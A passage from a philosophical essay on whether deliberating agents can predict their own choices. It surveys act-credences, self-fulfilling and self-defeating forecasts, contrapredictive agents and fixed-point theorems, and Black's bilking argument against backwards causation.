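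Other cases involve agents who do not know who they are. Suppose Anna reads about a diner's tastes and habits and concludes that the diner will probably order red. She then discovers that she is the diner. It would be odd if her credence then disappeared. If she has read about two diners and knows only that she is one of them, the strong thesis seems to require her to have no credence about either. Hájek says this remains the only safe policy even if she is 99.9% sure which one she is.

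If agents can't have credences about their own acts, they also can't have credences about some other things. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a credence that she will be worried, he would need to have the same credence that he will go to Iraq. The strong thesis rules out a credence that he will go, so it also rules out a credence that she will be worried.

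The connection does not have to be this tight, as the student's credence about passing her exam showed. In general, let A be an act and E an event that the agent thinks is correlated with it. By the law of total probability,

P(E) = P(E | A) · P(A) + P(E | not-A) · (1 − P(A)).

Solving for P(A) gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance she will be worried if he goes to Iraq and a 10% chance if he goes to Italy. If his overall credence that she will be worried is 0.3, his credence that he will go to Iraq must be (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Without a credence about his own choice, he can say only that the probability that she will be worried is between 0.1 and 0.9.

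The formula has no solution when E is equally likely whether or not the agent does A, because the denominator is zero. Anna can therefore keep her credence in rain while she chooses a wine. But she can't keep her credence about what a twin will order if she expects the twin to choose as she does, or about what she will order next Tuesday if she expects to choose the same way again.

Levi accepts a consequence of this kind in Newcomb's problem. He says the usual treatment needs unconditional probabilities for the predictor's forecasts, and these fix probabilities for the agent's options. Hájek takes causal decision theory's need for such probabilities as a reason to allow act-credences. Levi instead concludes that if deliberation crowds out prediction, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. That conclusion makes the strong thesis look less attractive to anyone who isn't already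 convinced of it.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Anyone who accepts act-credences has a related problem. Suppose Anna decides on white. Her credence that she will have red falls from 2/3 to almost nothing, although she seems to have learned nothing. Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote, suspected that this was what really bothered people about act-credences. His answer draws on the philosopher David Velleman's idea of a self-fulfilling belief, one that tends to become true because it is held.

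*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes, 2016) illustrates Velleman's view with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some inclination to do each. Velleman thinks that agents have a standing desire to know what they are doing, which gives them an extra motive to do what they expect to do. This motive may be enough to make Tamsin do whichever of the two she comes to believe she will do. Since she knows this, she can adopt either belief "without risk of being wrong". Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, and he takes her decision to be such a belief.

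Velleman thinks she has this freedom even if her total evidence proves that she will go to bed. Part of that evidence is that she would stay up if she believed she would, and he thinks this part permits her to believe that she will stay up. But if someone has glued her to the armchair, she is not free to believe that she will go to bed, because believing it will not get her there.

Joyce is concerned with an agent's beliefs about her decision, while Velleman is concerned with her beliefs about her act. As white comes to look better to Anna, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it. This confidence tends to make itself true, so each increase is evidence for itself, and she has decided when she is certain. Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent who thinks of herself as free does not have to fit her beliefs about what she will do to the evidence she had beforehand. He calls this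 the *evidential autonomy thesis*. The waiter should take seriously Anna's record of choosing red two times in three, but she may set it aside. Joyce limits this freedom to the choice she is making now.

Fernandes objects that someone can be justified in holding a belief once she has it, even if she wasn't justified in adopting it. In a case adapted from Rae Langton, Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever he believes Santa will bring. His mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believes he will get a toy bear, he will get one, and the same goes for other presents. Even after working this out, he has no grounds yet for believing he will get a bear. He would just be picking a belief because it would come true.

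A more modest reading of Joyce avoids the objection. Once Anna has compared the wines and found herself inclined towards white, that inclination is better evidence of what she will choose tonight than her record is. Hájek understands Joyce in roughly this way, and says that an agent's own volition can "trump" the public evidence. On this reading, Anna is following her evidence, which includes some that the waiter lacks, but she still can't ignore her record before she has an inclination.

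### The blank arrivals board

Liu and Price think that Hájek exaggerates how bad credence gaps are. In *Heart of DARCness*, they imagine an old-fashioned airport arrivals board that shows a flight as 45 minutes late. The flaps start to spin, and when they stop, the board shows the flight as 90 minutes late. While the flaps are spinning, the board shows no arrival time, and nobody would find this paradoxical.

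They compare the board to the detective Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, but we have no other figure. Her opinion on whether the butler will strike again is equally unsettled. Real people need time to update, so conditionalization and Reflection don't describe them exactly, even when they aren't choosing anything. If deliberation is a kind of updating, gaps in Anna's credences about the wine should be no more alarming than gaps in Miss Marple's about the butler.

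This answers the complaint that such gaps would be extraordinary, but it doesn't show that Anna has one. A board could have a second screen that stays on while the flaps turn. If someone asked Miss Marple, halfway round the garden, whether to lock the butler in his room, she would probably have a view. Liu and Price accept that she might keep the old 75% as a record, marked as under review, whether or not we call it a credence.

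They base their stronger argument on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks Anna whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window instead of examining her mind for evidence of a belief. The question about her belief is transparent to a question about the weather. She does need evidence about a state of mind to find out what she believed yesterday, or what her brother believes now. Moran calls this second kind of inquiry theoretical and the first kind deliberative. He thinks that someone deciding what to do likewise answers "what am I going to do now?" by considering what they have most reason to do.

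Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He has to decide about today but can only forecast tomorrow. He keeps getting the forecast wrong, so one morning the owner asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. For someone who is still deciding, the second question just repeats the first. Liu and Price also use transparency to answer Hájek's point that Anna should know more about her choice than an onlooker does. They agree that she will know first, but say she will know by making the choice rather than by studying herself.

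Transparency explains well why Anna doesn't consult her record when the waiter asks what she would like, but it is less clear that transparency leaves her without a credence. Hájek points out that people have many credences they aren't attending to, and Anna's 2/3 could be one of them while she reads the wine list. If the waiter's colleague asked her to guess what she would order, she could say "probably red, I usually do" and go on reading. Liu and Price would reply that this 2/3 is a stored forecast that has lost its usual authority during deliberation.

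### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Liu and Price conclude, with good evidence, that Levi and Joyce largely agree despite appearances. Levi called act-credences a useless epiphenomenon, and Joyce, defending them, called them "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory". Neither lets them affect an option's expected utility, and Joyce says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Joyce counts what Ramsey would call an intention as partly a belief, so he finds a belief about the act during deliberation, whereas Ramsey finds one only afterwards. Price later suggested that a deliberating agent may have "muted" act-credences, which do not guide her decision. Hájek welcomed this as a retreat, since a muted credence is still a credence.

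Some of the disagreement is about more than words, however. Suppose a reliable source tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she fully believes it. On Levi's view, she can no longer deliberate about staying up. On Velleman's and Joyce's views, she still can, because her freedom never depended on her not knowing. Fernandes made this point against an earlier paper of Price's that conflated the two approaches, and it seems to apply here too. Liu and Price themselves find Joyce's thesis a little too weak. He says that a deliberator *need not* follow the earlier evidence, while they think she cannot follow it, because by deliberating she has left that kind of inquiry.

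The spreading gaps also matter in practice. The man choosing a holiday may want to know how likely his wife is to be worried, and whether he may have a credence about that doesn't depend on how we define "intention". In Skyrms's and Arntzenius's theories, act-credences help determine expected utilities, so these theories can't be right if such credences should play no part in evaluating options.

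### Running a marathon

Vavova thinks choosing wine is too easy to show what is puzzling about self-prediction, because Anna can order either glass as soon as she decides. In a case Vavova takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, someone is thinking about running a marathon, which requires months of training. She has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions, which suggests a 30% chance that she will keep this one. She would go against her evidence if she believed she would succeed, but if she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she could sincerely resolve to run. Yet people would have to give up a great deal if they never resolved to do anything difficult.

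Vavova compares this with a runner who always keeps her resolutions but can enter the race only by winning a lottery, which she has a 30% chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner shouldn't think of her 30% as the second thinks of hers, because the first can decide whether to keep training. If she treats her persistence like a lottery draw, she is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may cause her to fail.

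Vavova complains that Hájek parodied arguments from agency like this one instead of reconstructing the best version. She concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction. A smoker who wants to quit should know how often people fail, because it is a reason to find support and to avoid starting the attempt in a stressful month. But he should not treat the failure rate as a fact he can only adjust to. She tentatively suggests that his credence that he will quit might be more optimistic than the statistics, because the outcome is up to him, or might match them but be less firm. She admits that the more optimistic credence would break the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Either way, he has a credence, so the gaps might not arise.

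This is a fair criticism of Hájek's choice of example, but it doesn't defend the strong thesis as Levi and Spohn stated it. The runner's poor record comes mostly from cold mornings weeks after she has made a resolution. The thesis covers only the choice she is making now, so she can still forecast what she will do on those mornings.

### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known case about later choices is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. An editor asks the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But he expects that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining and letting someone else do it. Only his own later choices would stop him from writing it.

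Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10 to him, accepting and not writing it is worth 0, and declining is worth 6. If his credence that he would write the review after accepting is p, accepting has an expected value of 10p, so he should accept only if p is above 0.6. Given his history, p might be 0.2, which would make the expected value of accepting 2.

Jackson and Pargetter thought the professor should decline. They were actualists, who judge an option by what the agent would go on to do if he took it. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting and then writing is the best course he is able to follow. White (2020) notes in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* that most of this debate concerns what is right given all the facts, including facts the agent doesn't know. Whether the professor should use his forecast is a slightly different question.

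White fairly presents the case against using it. He imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. When others urge him to save it, he agrees that this would be better, but says he was only predicting. He is speculating about his own conduct when he should be deciding it. The professor seems to do the same if he says "I won't write it" merely as a prediction.

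But White thinks a ban on such forecasts would go too far, because imperfect people have a responsibility to manage their faults. Someone who nearly always says something cruel when she telephones her mother probably shouldn't call on Mother's Day, even though she could call and be kind. White accepts Spohn and Levi's point that the probability of an option gives no reason for or against choosing it. But the choice she is making now is whether to call, and a forecast of what she will say isn't a forecast of that choice. In *Uncertainty and Control*, Hansson draws the line at what the agent controls now. If the professor can now settle what he will do next month, he can treat accepting and writing as a single decision. If he can't, he should base his answer on the various things he might later do.

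Hieronymi also thinks that the professor should decline. In her view, the trouble is that he expects to do something he now thinks he shouldn't, so he can't count on himself. His forecast of his own weakness isn't a bad reason merely because it is a forecast, since a whistle-blower may reasonably decide to come forward partly because she is confident that she won't back down later. The professor could look for a way to change the forecast, such as a side bet that gives him a stronger reason to finish. If he can't find one, simply resolving to do better would be irresponsible, because other people are depending on the review.

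Forecasts of this kind are easy to abuse. In White's example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. White's rule against such opportunism is that we may not use a failing we expect in ourselves to get benefits we would have to give up if we were better people. In another version, Pierre tells the secret now because he expects that he would otherwise let it out when it would do more harm. Hieronymi finds this acceptable because, on her own rule, we may plan around a failing as long as we are still guided by the reasons we would act on if we could rely on ourselves. By this standard, the professor may decline so that the review gets written, but he may not use his laziness as an excuse for a free month.

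If he accepts anyway, he will eventually have to decide whether to start writing. His record will be as bad as ever, and he may still think he probably won't start. That forecast was a good reason to decline the invitation, but it is not a reason to put off writing now, because whether to start is the choice he is making.

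## A forecast announced to someone determined to defy it

If an agent cares whether a forecast about them comes true, the forecast can give them a reason to act. Suppose again that Anna is certain it will stay dry, so leaving the umbrella is worth 10 to her and taking it is worth 6. Her brother announces what she will do. She is tired of being predictable, and proving him wrong is worth an extra 5.

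| | Leave the umbrella | Take the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| He forecasts that she leaves it | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| He forecasts that she takes it | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6 |

Whatever her brother announces, she does better by doing the other thing. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) calls such a person a *contrapredictive*. Such a person values surprising the predictor more than the largest difference in value between her options, here 5 against 4. If surprising her brother were worth only 3, she would leave the umbrella even after hearing that she would (10 against 9), and his announced forecast would be correct.

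### Two acts and no fixed point

Let r(x) be what Anna does when her brother announces x. Then r(leave) = take and r(take) = leave. A stable forecast would be an x with r(x) = x, and no such x exists. More options would not help him, since she only needs to pick something other than the act he names.

The defier can be a simple machine without free will in any demanding sense. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box could exist in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Anyone who knows which prediction the box received can tell which light will flash, but any prediction fed to the box will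 be wrong.

People often suggest that the predictor should work out a forecast and then reverse it before announcing it. David Lewis and Jane Richardson reply in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the defier responds to the forecast the predictor finally announces, however many times he has reversed it.

### Working out a secret forecast

Her brother could keep his forecast to himself. Social scientists already knew in 1965 that publishing a forecast can make it false, and Scriven started with cases like the pollsters' "Dewey will win". But people can also infer a forecast that nobody announced. If an insurer refuses to cover a driver against collisions, the driver can tell that the insurer expects an accident and may drive more carefully.

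Scriven argued that keeping a forecast secret does not help the predictor if the agent can work it out. Suppose Anna's brother infers what she will do from some information, and Anna has the same information and enough time to draw the same conclusions. If it implied that she will leave the umbrella, she would realise that he expects this, and she would take it. The information would then have implied something false. So if the information is true, Scriven concluded, it does not imply which option she will choose. He called this an essential unpredictability and compared it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Giving the predictor more information lets him make some new forecasts, but he still can't make others.

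If Anna can't work out the forecast, she can toss a coin, which gives her an even chance of surprising him. Working it out improves her expected payoff by half the value of a surprise, or 2.5. With n options, the advantage over choosing at random is 1/n of the value of a surprise, so it shrinks as the number of options grows.

Lewis and Richardson objected that Scriven had unknowingly assumed that the predictor and the defier can both finish their calculations. They allowed that both might know all the relevant facts and never make a mistake. But the predictor has to work through the defier's reasoning, which includes her attempt to work through his, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. As a toy example, suppose each needs at least one more step than the other takes. If he takes m steps and she takes n, he finishes only if m ≥ n + 1 and she finishes only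 if n ≥ m + 1. These conditions can't both hold, so the two can't both finish.

The predictor is right if he finishes his calculation and the defier doesn't finish hers, but he has to guess if he doesn't finish. It may still be true that for every predictor there could be a defier he fails to predict, and that for every defier there could be a predictor who succeeds. Scriven needed a single defier whom no possible predictor could predict, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe in one. They also considered a defier who can delay her choice for as long as she needs. If she can have unlimited time, so can the predictor, and unless both can finish, neither ever stops calculating.

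This is a good objection to the version with a secret forecast, but not to the announced one. If Anna's brother hands her his written forecast at noon and she leaves at one, she only has to read it and do the opposite, however many years he spent calculating.

### Predicting from outside

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, therefore went back to announced forecasts and fixed the time at which the predictor must give one. Their explanation depends on whether the predictor is *embedded* in the world it predicts or *external* to it. An embedded predictor's forecast is a physical event in that world, such as ink on a slip of paper. An external predictor observes the whole world from outside and affects nothing in it.

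Let U₀ be the state of a deterministic world before the forecast, P the forecast that the embedded predictor prints, and A the act, with 0 for leaving the umbrella and 1 for taking it. Since the world is deterministic, U₀ fixes both:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

The external predictor makes its own forecast, P\*, which is correct only if P\* = A. This gives three equations in three unknowns, and the predictor can always solve them by working out A. The embedded predictor's forecast is correct only if P = A. This also gives three equations, but there are only two unknowns, and the first two equations already determine both. If Anna defies the forecast she reads, then A = not-P, so the forecast would be correct only if P = not-P, which is impossible.

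Suppose the embedded predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Anna reads the 0 and takes the umbrella, as the external predictor predicted. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the embedded predictor could also infer this from its own default and Anna's policy of doing the opposite of what it prints. But it cannot print the right answer, because if it printed 1, she would leave the umbrella behind.

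They conclude that Scriven confused what the information implies with what someone can tell Anna. The information may imply what she will do even though nobody can derive the answer and reveal it to her without making it false. They seem right, and one of Scriven's own examples supports them. He tried to show that he could defy any forecast by imagining a predictor who repeatedly guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces each guess, after which he turns the other way. Scriven reasoned that each guess has an even chance of matching an omniscient psychologist's forecast, so after ten rounds the chance that he has never defied such a forecast would be less than one in a thousand. But an omniscient psychologist would also know each guess in advance, so she could silently forecast the opposite and be right all ten times.

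A predictor can be part of the same universe as what it predicts and still be external for practical purposes. Astronomers, for example, can ignore the gravitational pull of their own calculations on Jupiter. Similarly, a neighbour who overhears Anna's brother can forecast that she will do the opposite of what he predicts, provided that she isn't trying to defy the neighbour as well. Scriven noted that an agent with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors. Anna has only two options, so if her brother and the neighbour announce opposite forecasts about the umbrella, she has to prove one of them right.

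So a forecast can succeed if the agent never learns of it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts a rebel called Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. We can't infer from this how accurate it would be if he saw them.

### Laws and lucky guesses

Ismael thinks this leaves something unexplained. In a deterministic world, the past state and the laws imply what the light box will do. An embedded predictor who knew both could apparently calculate the answer, whether or not it then had to feed the answer into the box. Ismael calls such a predictor a natural oracle and asks why there can't be one.

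In 2019 she answered that nobody inside the world can have the information. In Newton's physics, a complete list of past events determines the next one only if we add that the list is complete, because another body somewhere could have exerted a further force. Observing particular things can't establish that there is nothing else. In special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so events too far away to have affected Anna's brother when he made his forecast at noon may still affect Anna by the time she leaves at one.

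In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst replies that the predictor doesn't need to know the missing facts, because it could guess them correctly by luck. If it then calculated correctly and fed the result into the box, the box would still make the prediction false, so ignorance can't fully explain why the prediction fails. Dorst also imagines a universe made of a grid of cells with clearly marked edges, whose inhabitants might be able to survey all of it.

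Dorst prefers an answer from Ismael's 2016 book, *How Physics Makes Us Free*, where she used the case against the view that laws govern what happens. On the rival view, called Humean after David Hume, laws only summarise the whole history of the world, including its future. Dorst compares them to a melody, which depends partly on notes that nobody has played yet. The predictor's forecast and the box's response are among the events that the laws summarise. So if the predictor was right about the past state and calculated correctly, it must have been wrong about the laws, because its own failure helps to determine what they are. This explains the predictor's unlucky guesses as well as its ignorance. Dorst admits that the answer requires a strong assumption, since it works only if the future does not yet exist in any sense, and that is hard to reconcile with relativity.

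Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, deny that the case requires us to give up natural oracles. In their version, someone says "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow", and adds that on hearing this you will choose not to have eggs. This is incoherent, and we can see why without a theory of laws or determinism.

Dorst accepts that the combination is logically impossible but asks what stops the predictor from guessing correctly. Part of the answer may be that the predictor's guess is an effect of the state it is trying to guess. Some past states lead a predictor to guess them correctly, but none of those also leads the predictor to calculate correctly and give the result to a working defier. Dorst might call this a restatement of the impossibility. Still, the question about Anna doesn't depend on which theory of laws is true,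 because she can defy her brother under any of them.

### Turing, Popper and predicting oneself

Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to a result in the theory of computation. Takács sets out and defends this argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt. If such a program, H, existed, we could write a second program, D, that runs H to predict its own behavior. D would loop forever if H predicted that it would halt, and halt if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

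D treats H as Anna treats her brother. Gijsbers infers that the paradox requires neither an announcement nor an embedded predictor. It is enough that the agent can carry out the same calculation as the predictor. A predictor outside the universe would also fail if the agent could run its forecasting method.

This corrects Rummens and Cuypers on one point, since being outside the world does not protect a predictor whose method the agent can copy. But Anna could copy an external predictor's calculation only if she had all its data and enough time to finish, and Lewis and Richardson's objection applies to that assumption. The halting problem also seems unnecessary for the simplest cases. The light box has two possible inputs, so anyone can list what it does for each. Ismael makes a related reply to the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why we can't predict our own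 decisions. She says that even someone who could solve the halting problem could use a forecast of his decision to decide the other way.

Karl Popper argued in 1950, before Scriven, that no physical predictor can completely predict itself. Rummens and Cuypers describe three arguments for this claim. Two are, roughly, that a predictor can't describe its own act of describing and that it can't hold enough information about itself. The other uses Gödel's theorem. In it, a computer has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a mathematical question about the consistency of its own information, which it cannot in fact decide. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build a computer that returns an error message whenever it meets a mathematical question, and that the error message would be easy to predict.

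A more useful idea of Popper's is that once the agent's behaviour depends on the predictor's, the two form a single system, so a predictor who wants to forecast the agent has to forecast himself. Takács takes this to be the real source of the paradox. Her argument adapts one by Donald MacKay, who imagined a brain that works like clockwork. Peter gives a computer complete data about his brain and the laws that govern it, and the computer calculates what he will decide. When he reads the forecast, his brain changes in a way the calculation did not include. If he recalculates from the new state and reads the new result, his brain changes again. Takács concludes that he can never predict his own decision.

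The conclusion is too strong, because Peter's decision may stay the same even though reading the screen changes his brain. If the screen says he will leave his umbrella at home and he sees no reason to take it, he leaves it, and the forecast was correct. Takács says only that the prediction *can* become obsolete. Her argument does show that Peter can't rely on a forecast that left out the effect of reading it. He needs a stable forecast, one that stays correct after he reads it.

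### Defying your own forecast

Scriven and *Does deliberation limit prediction?* both consider an agent who is her own predictor. Suppose Anna enjoys acting against her own expectations as much as proving her brother wrong. If she expects to leave the umbrella, she would rather take it. When she notices this, she expects to take it, and then she would rather leave it. So she cannot settle on either forecast. She has no outside predictor to outpace, and thinking faster only makes her change her mind more often.

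She will still do something, since she has to leave the house. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* suggests that an agent like this may be unable to defy a forecast she makes just before acting. If she can't help forming an accurate forecast between settling on an act and performing it, she has no time left to defy it. If she doesn't form one, her last forecast is wrong.

So if an agent always defies forecasts of which act she will perform, and has time to respond, no such forecast is stable, whether it comes from her brother or from herself. This instability doesn't support the strong thesis, because she can still hold a forecast. She may be confident for a moment that she will leave the umbrella, and that confidence may be what makes her take it. The instability gives the weak thesis a little support, since a defier who knew all this about herself would be foolish to be certain of either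 act. But the weak thesis covers everyone who deliberates, and most people are not defiers. Rummens and Cuypers mention someone who hears a prediction that he will help a neighbour fix his shed tomorrow. He sees no good reason not to help, so he helps, and the prediction doesn't make him any less free.

The defier is also an exception to Joyce's rule that an agent should never do something because she is likely, or unlikely, to do it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* objects that if Bob enjoys defying predictions, he can take them into account, including his own, without committing a fallacy. This seems right, because the forecast has become part of what he cares about. When Anna takes her umbrella to annoy her brother, his forecast affects how good each outcome is, as the table at the start shows.

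Self-forecasts can also go wrong in the opposite way, when any forecast would come true. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a "fatalist" mechanism that always does what someone has predicted. Its response is r(x) = x, so every forecast is stable. Ismael gives a similar example with an oracle that displays its answers on a screen. It can't answer correctly if we ask whether the answer it is about to display is "no", but it can't answer incorrectly if we ask which answer it is about to display. Ismael thinks that someone asking herself what she will decide is in the second position, and that a decision is therefore a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, much as Velleman thought. If Anna would leave the umbrella if she expected to leave it, and take it if she expected to take it, both forecasts are stable, and she has to choose on grounds other than stability.

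### When a public forecast can be correct

So far the brother has had to name an act. He has more options if he can announce a probability. Scriven thought that a defier could falsify statistical forecasts just as easily. If the forecast is that she will do something r% of the time, she can do it (100 − r)% of the time. But this rule doesn't falsify a forecast of 50%. If Anna's brother says that she takes the umbrella on 50% of mornings, she makes his forecast true by following the rule.

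Two papers from 1954 had already shown that this is no accident. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered public forecasts in economics, where a predicted price can change how much people produce and so change the price. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the likely winner or towards the underdog. All three argued that a forecaster who knows how people will respond can allow for it, though many people had thought that such forecasts must be self-defeating. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a correct forecast exists.

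The proof is short for a single probability. Let r(p) again be the chance that Anna takes the umbrella after hearing the forecast p. Suppose r is continuous, meaning roughly that a small enough change in the forecast changes the chance only slightly. The difference r(p) − p is r(0) at p = 0, which can't be negative, and r(1) − 1 at p = 1, which can't be positive. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must be zero somewhere, and there r(p) = p. Brouwer's theorem extends this to several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

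Suppose Anna's response is r(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. The more likely her brother says she is to take the umbrella, the less likely she is to take it. If he announces 0.9, the chance falls to 0.18. If he announces 0.18, it rises to 0.756. To find the stable forecast he solves

p = 0.9 − 0.8p, so 1.8p = 0.9 and p = 0.5.

He can announce 0.5 and be correct, although Anna is still pushing against everything he says.

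He could also find this number by trial and error. If he starts at 0.9 and each time announces the chance that his last forecast produced, his next forecasts are 0.18, 0.756, 0.295 and 0.664, and each error is a fifth smaller than the one before. This method fails if r(p) = 1 − p, because he would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. A stable forecast still exists in that case, since r(0.5) = 0.5.

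The proof fails if the response can jump. Suppose Anna only cares whether the probability her brother announces is below 0.5. If it is, the chance that she takes the umbrella is 0.8, and otherwise it is 0.2.

| Announced probability | Chance if r(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p | Chance if the response jumps at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 0.49 | 0.508 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

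The only possible values in the last column are 0.8 and 0.2. Announcing either one produces the other, so no announcement is correct. Bob's response is more extreme, since he does whatever someone gives a probability below 50% and refuses to do anything that someone gives 50% or more.

Scriven raised this problem for Simon. In an election between two candidates, the predicted winner changes at 50%, so voters' response to a forecast might well change abruptly there. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer candidate A, but 10 of them will switch if a poll predicts that A will get more than half the vote. A gets 45% after any forecast above 50% and 55% after any other forecast, so every forecast is wrong. If only 3 voters would switch, the pollster can announce 52% and be right.

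Scriven also pointed out that Simon's forecaster needs to know two things that the voters don't, namely how they would vote without a forecast and how they respond to one. A single rich defier could pay to find out both and then use his own vote to make the forecast's exact percentage wrong. With a finite number of voters, the result can change only in steps, so the continuous response is an idealisation that suits a probability better than a vote count. Anna could produce the exact probabilities in the example by consulting a random number generator each morning.

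Later work on public forecasts includes both negative and positive results. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may allow no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them.

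The jumping response has no fixed point, so the 2025 result can't mean that every response has one. It uses a different standard of accuracy, *outcome indistinguishability*, which counts forecasts as good enough if a chosen set of tests can't tell the outcomes they describe from the real ones. Anna's brother could meet a weaker standard of this kind by tossing a fair coin each morning and announcing either 0.49 or 0.51. Anna would take the umbrella with a chance of 0.8 after hearing 0.49 and 0.2 after hearing 0.51, so over a year she would take it about half the time. His record would pass a test that groups all forecasts near 0.5 together, even though Anna, who hears one number each morning, would know that it was wrong every time.

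## Houdini's coins: the bilking argument

Anna defies her brother by waiting for his forecast and then doing something else. In the 1950s, philosophers used the same manoeuvre in an argument about causation. They wanted to know whether an effect could come before its cause, as it would if a train crash on Tuesday caused a psychic to foresee it on Monday. They call this backwards causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), Michael Dummett defended the idea in 1954 and Antony Flew argued that it was contradictory. Two years later, Max Black published the example that most later writers discuss, in an article called *Why Cannot an Effect Precede Its Cause?*

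### A call and a toss

Houdini calls "heads" or "tails" one minute before someone tosses a penny, and over many trials he is always right. To make the case as favourable as possible to backwards causation, Garrett (2022), in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, says we should also assume good evidence that the calls don't influence the tosses, that nothing causes both, and that no earlier or simultaneous event causes the calls. Somebody then proposes that the toss causes the call.

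To test this, suppose Anna does the tossing. She waits until Houdini has called "heads", then either keeps the penny in her pocket or, if she has practised enough, makes it land tails. Philosophers call this bilking, from a word for cheating someone out of what he is owed. Flew introduced the term in 1954, and Garrett points out that Black never used it.

Both possible results look bad for backwards causation:

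- If Anna succeeds, Houdini has called "heads" and no penny has landed heads. Whatever caused this call, it was not a penny landing heads.
- If she keeps trying and always fails, the call seems to be controlling the penny. Black said we would have to accept that the call has a causal influence "of an esoteric sort" on the toss. That would be extraordinary, but the cause would at least come first.

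### When the penny lands tails

Suppose Anna bilks Houdini in 5 trials out of 100. The other 95 calls still match their tosses, and we can't infer from the 5 failures what caused those 95 matches. Black thought we could, and Garrett finds two arguments for this in Black's article, one about stopping the toss and one about forcing the other result.

If Anna sometimes stops the toss, then tosses cause only some of Houdini's calls, although the calls are all exactly alike. Black said this would be hard, if not impossible, to reconcile with the way we talk about causes. Garrett replies that events of one kind often have different causes on different occasions. One switch may keep a lamp on while that switch is down, and a second may take over whenever the first is up. In the same way, the toss might cause the call when Anna lets it go ahead, and her intervention might cause the call when she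 stops the toss.

Garrett admits that this arrangement is strange. Anna might fail to toss the penny because she forgot, or died, or because lightning struck, and each of these would have to be able to cause the earlier call. But Black claimed that backwards causation is impossible, and one coherent example is enough to refute that. Garrett agrees with Hume that we can't rule out any causal connection, however bizarre, without looking at the world.

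The reply has a drawback, which Garrett describes in *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction* without treating it as an objection. If stopping the toss would have caused the same call, Houdini would have called "heads" whether or not Anna tossed the penny. So even when the toss does cause the call, she can't use it to influence what he said. The reply keeps backwards causation possible, but only in a form that wouldn't give anyone a reason to act.

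Black's other argument was that if we *can* make the penny disagree with the call, Houdini will not always be right. This doesn't follow, because Anna may be able to force the other result every time but never do so, and then his record stays perfect. If we add that she sometimes does it, then he is sometimes wrong, but this shows nothing about the trials she left alone. Garrett concludes that neither argument proves backwards causation impossible, and he seems right. He adds that Black's reasoning could not apply to worlds that contain nobody to interfere, or worlds whose laws prevent the interference.

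A successful bilk does refute the stronger claim that Houdini's calls *always* match what happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant that seems to escape even this. Houdini stays silent in any trial in which someone will later stop the toss, so his silence also matches what happens. This could work if the experimenter decides by drawing lots. It can't work if Anna stops the toss whenever he has spoken and lets it go ahead whenever he hasn't, because whichever he does will then fail to match what follows. Her rule, like the defiant agent's response to a forecast, therefore has no fixed point.

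For this reason, the interferer's knowledge of what Houdini said matters more than Garrett allows. Garrett thinks Black's arguments don't depend on this knowledge, because a falling tree could stop the toss just as well. A tree could leave a call without a toss, but it might also happen to fall only in trials in which Houdini had stayed silent. Someone who hears the call and acts against it does not leave this to chance.

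### When something always goes wrong

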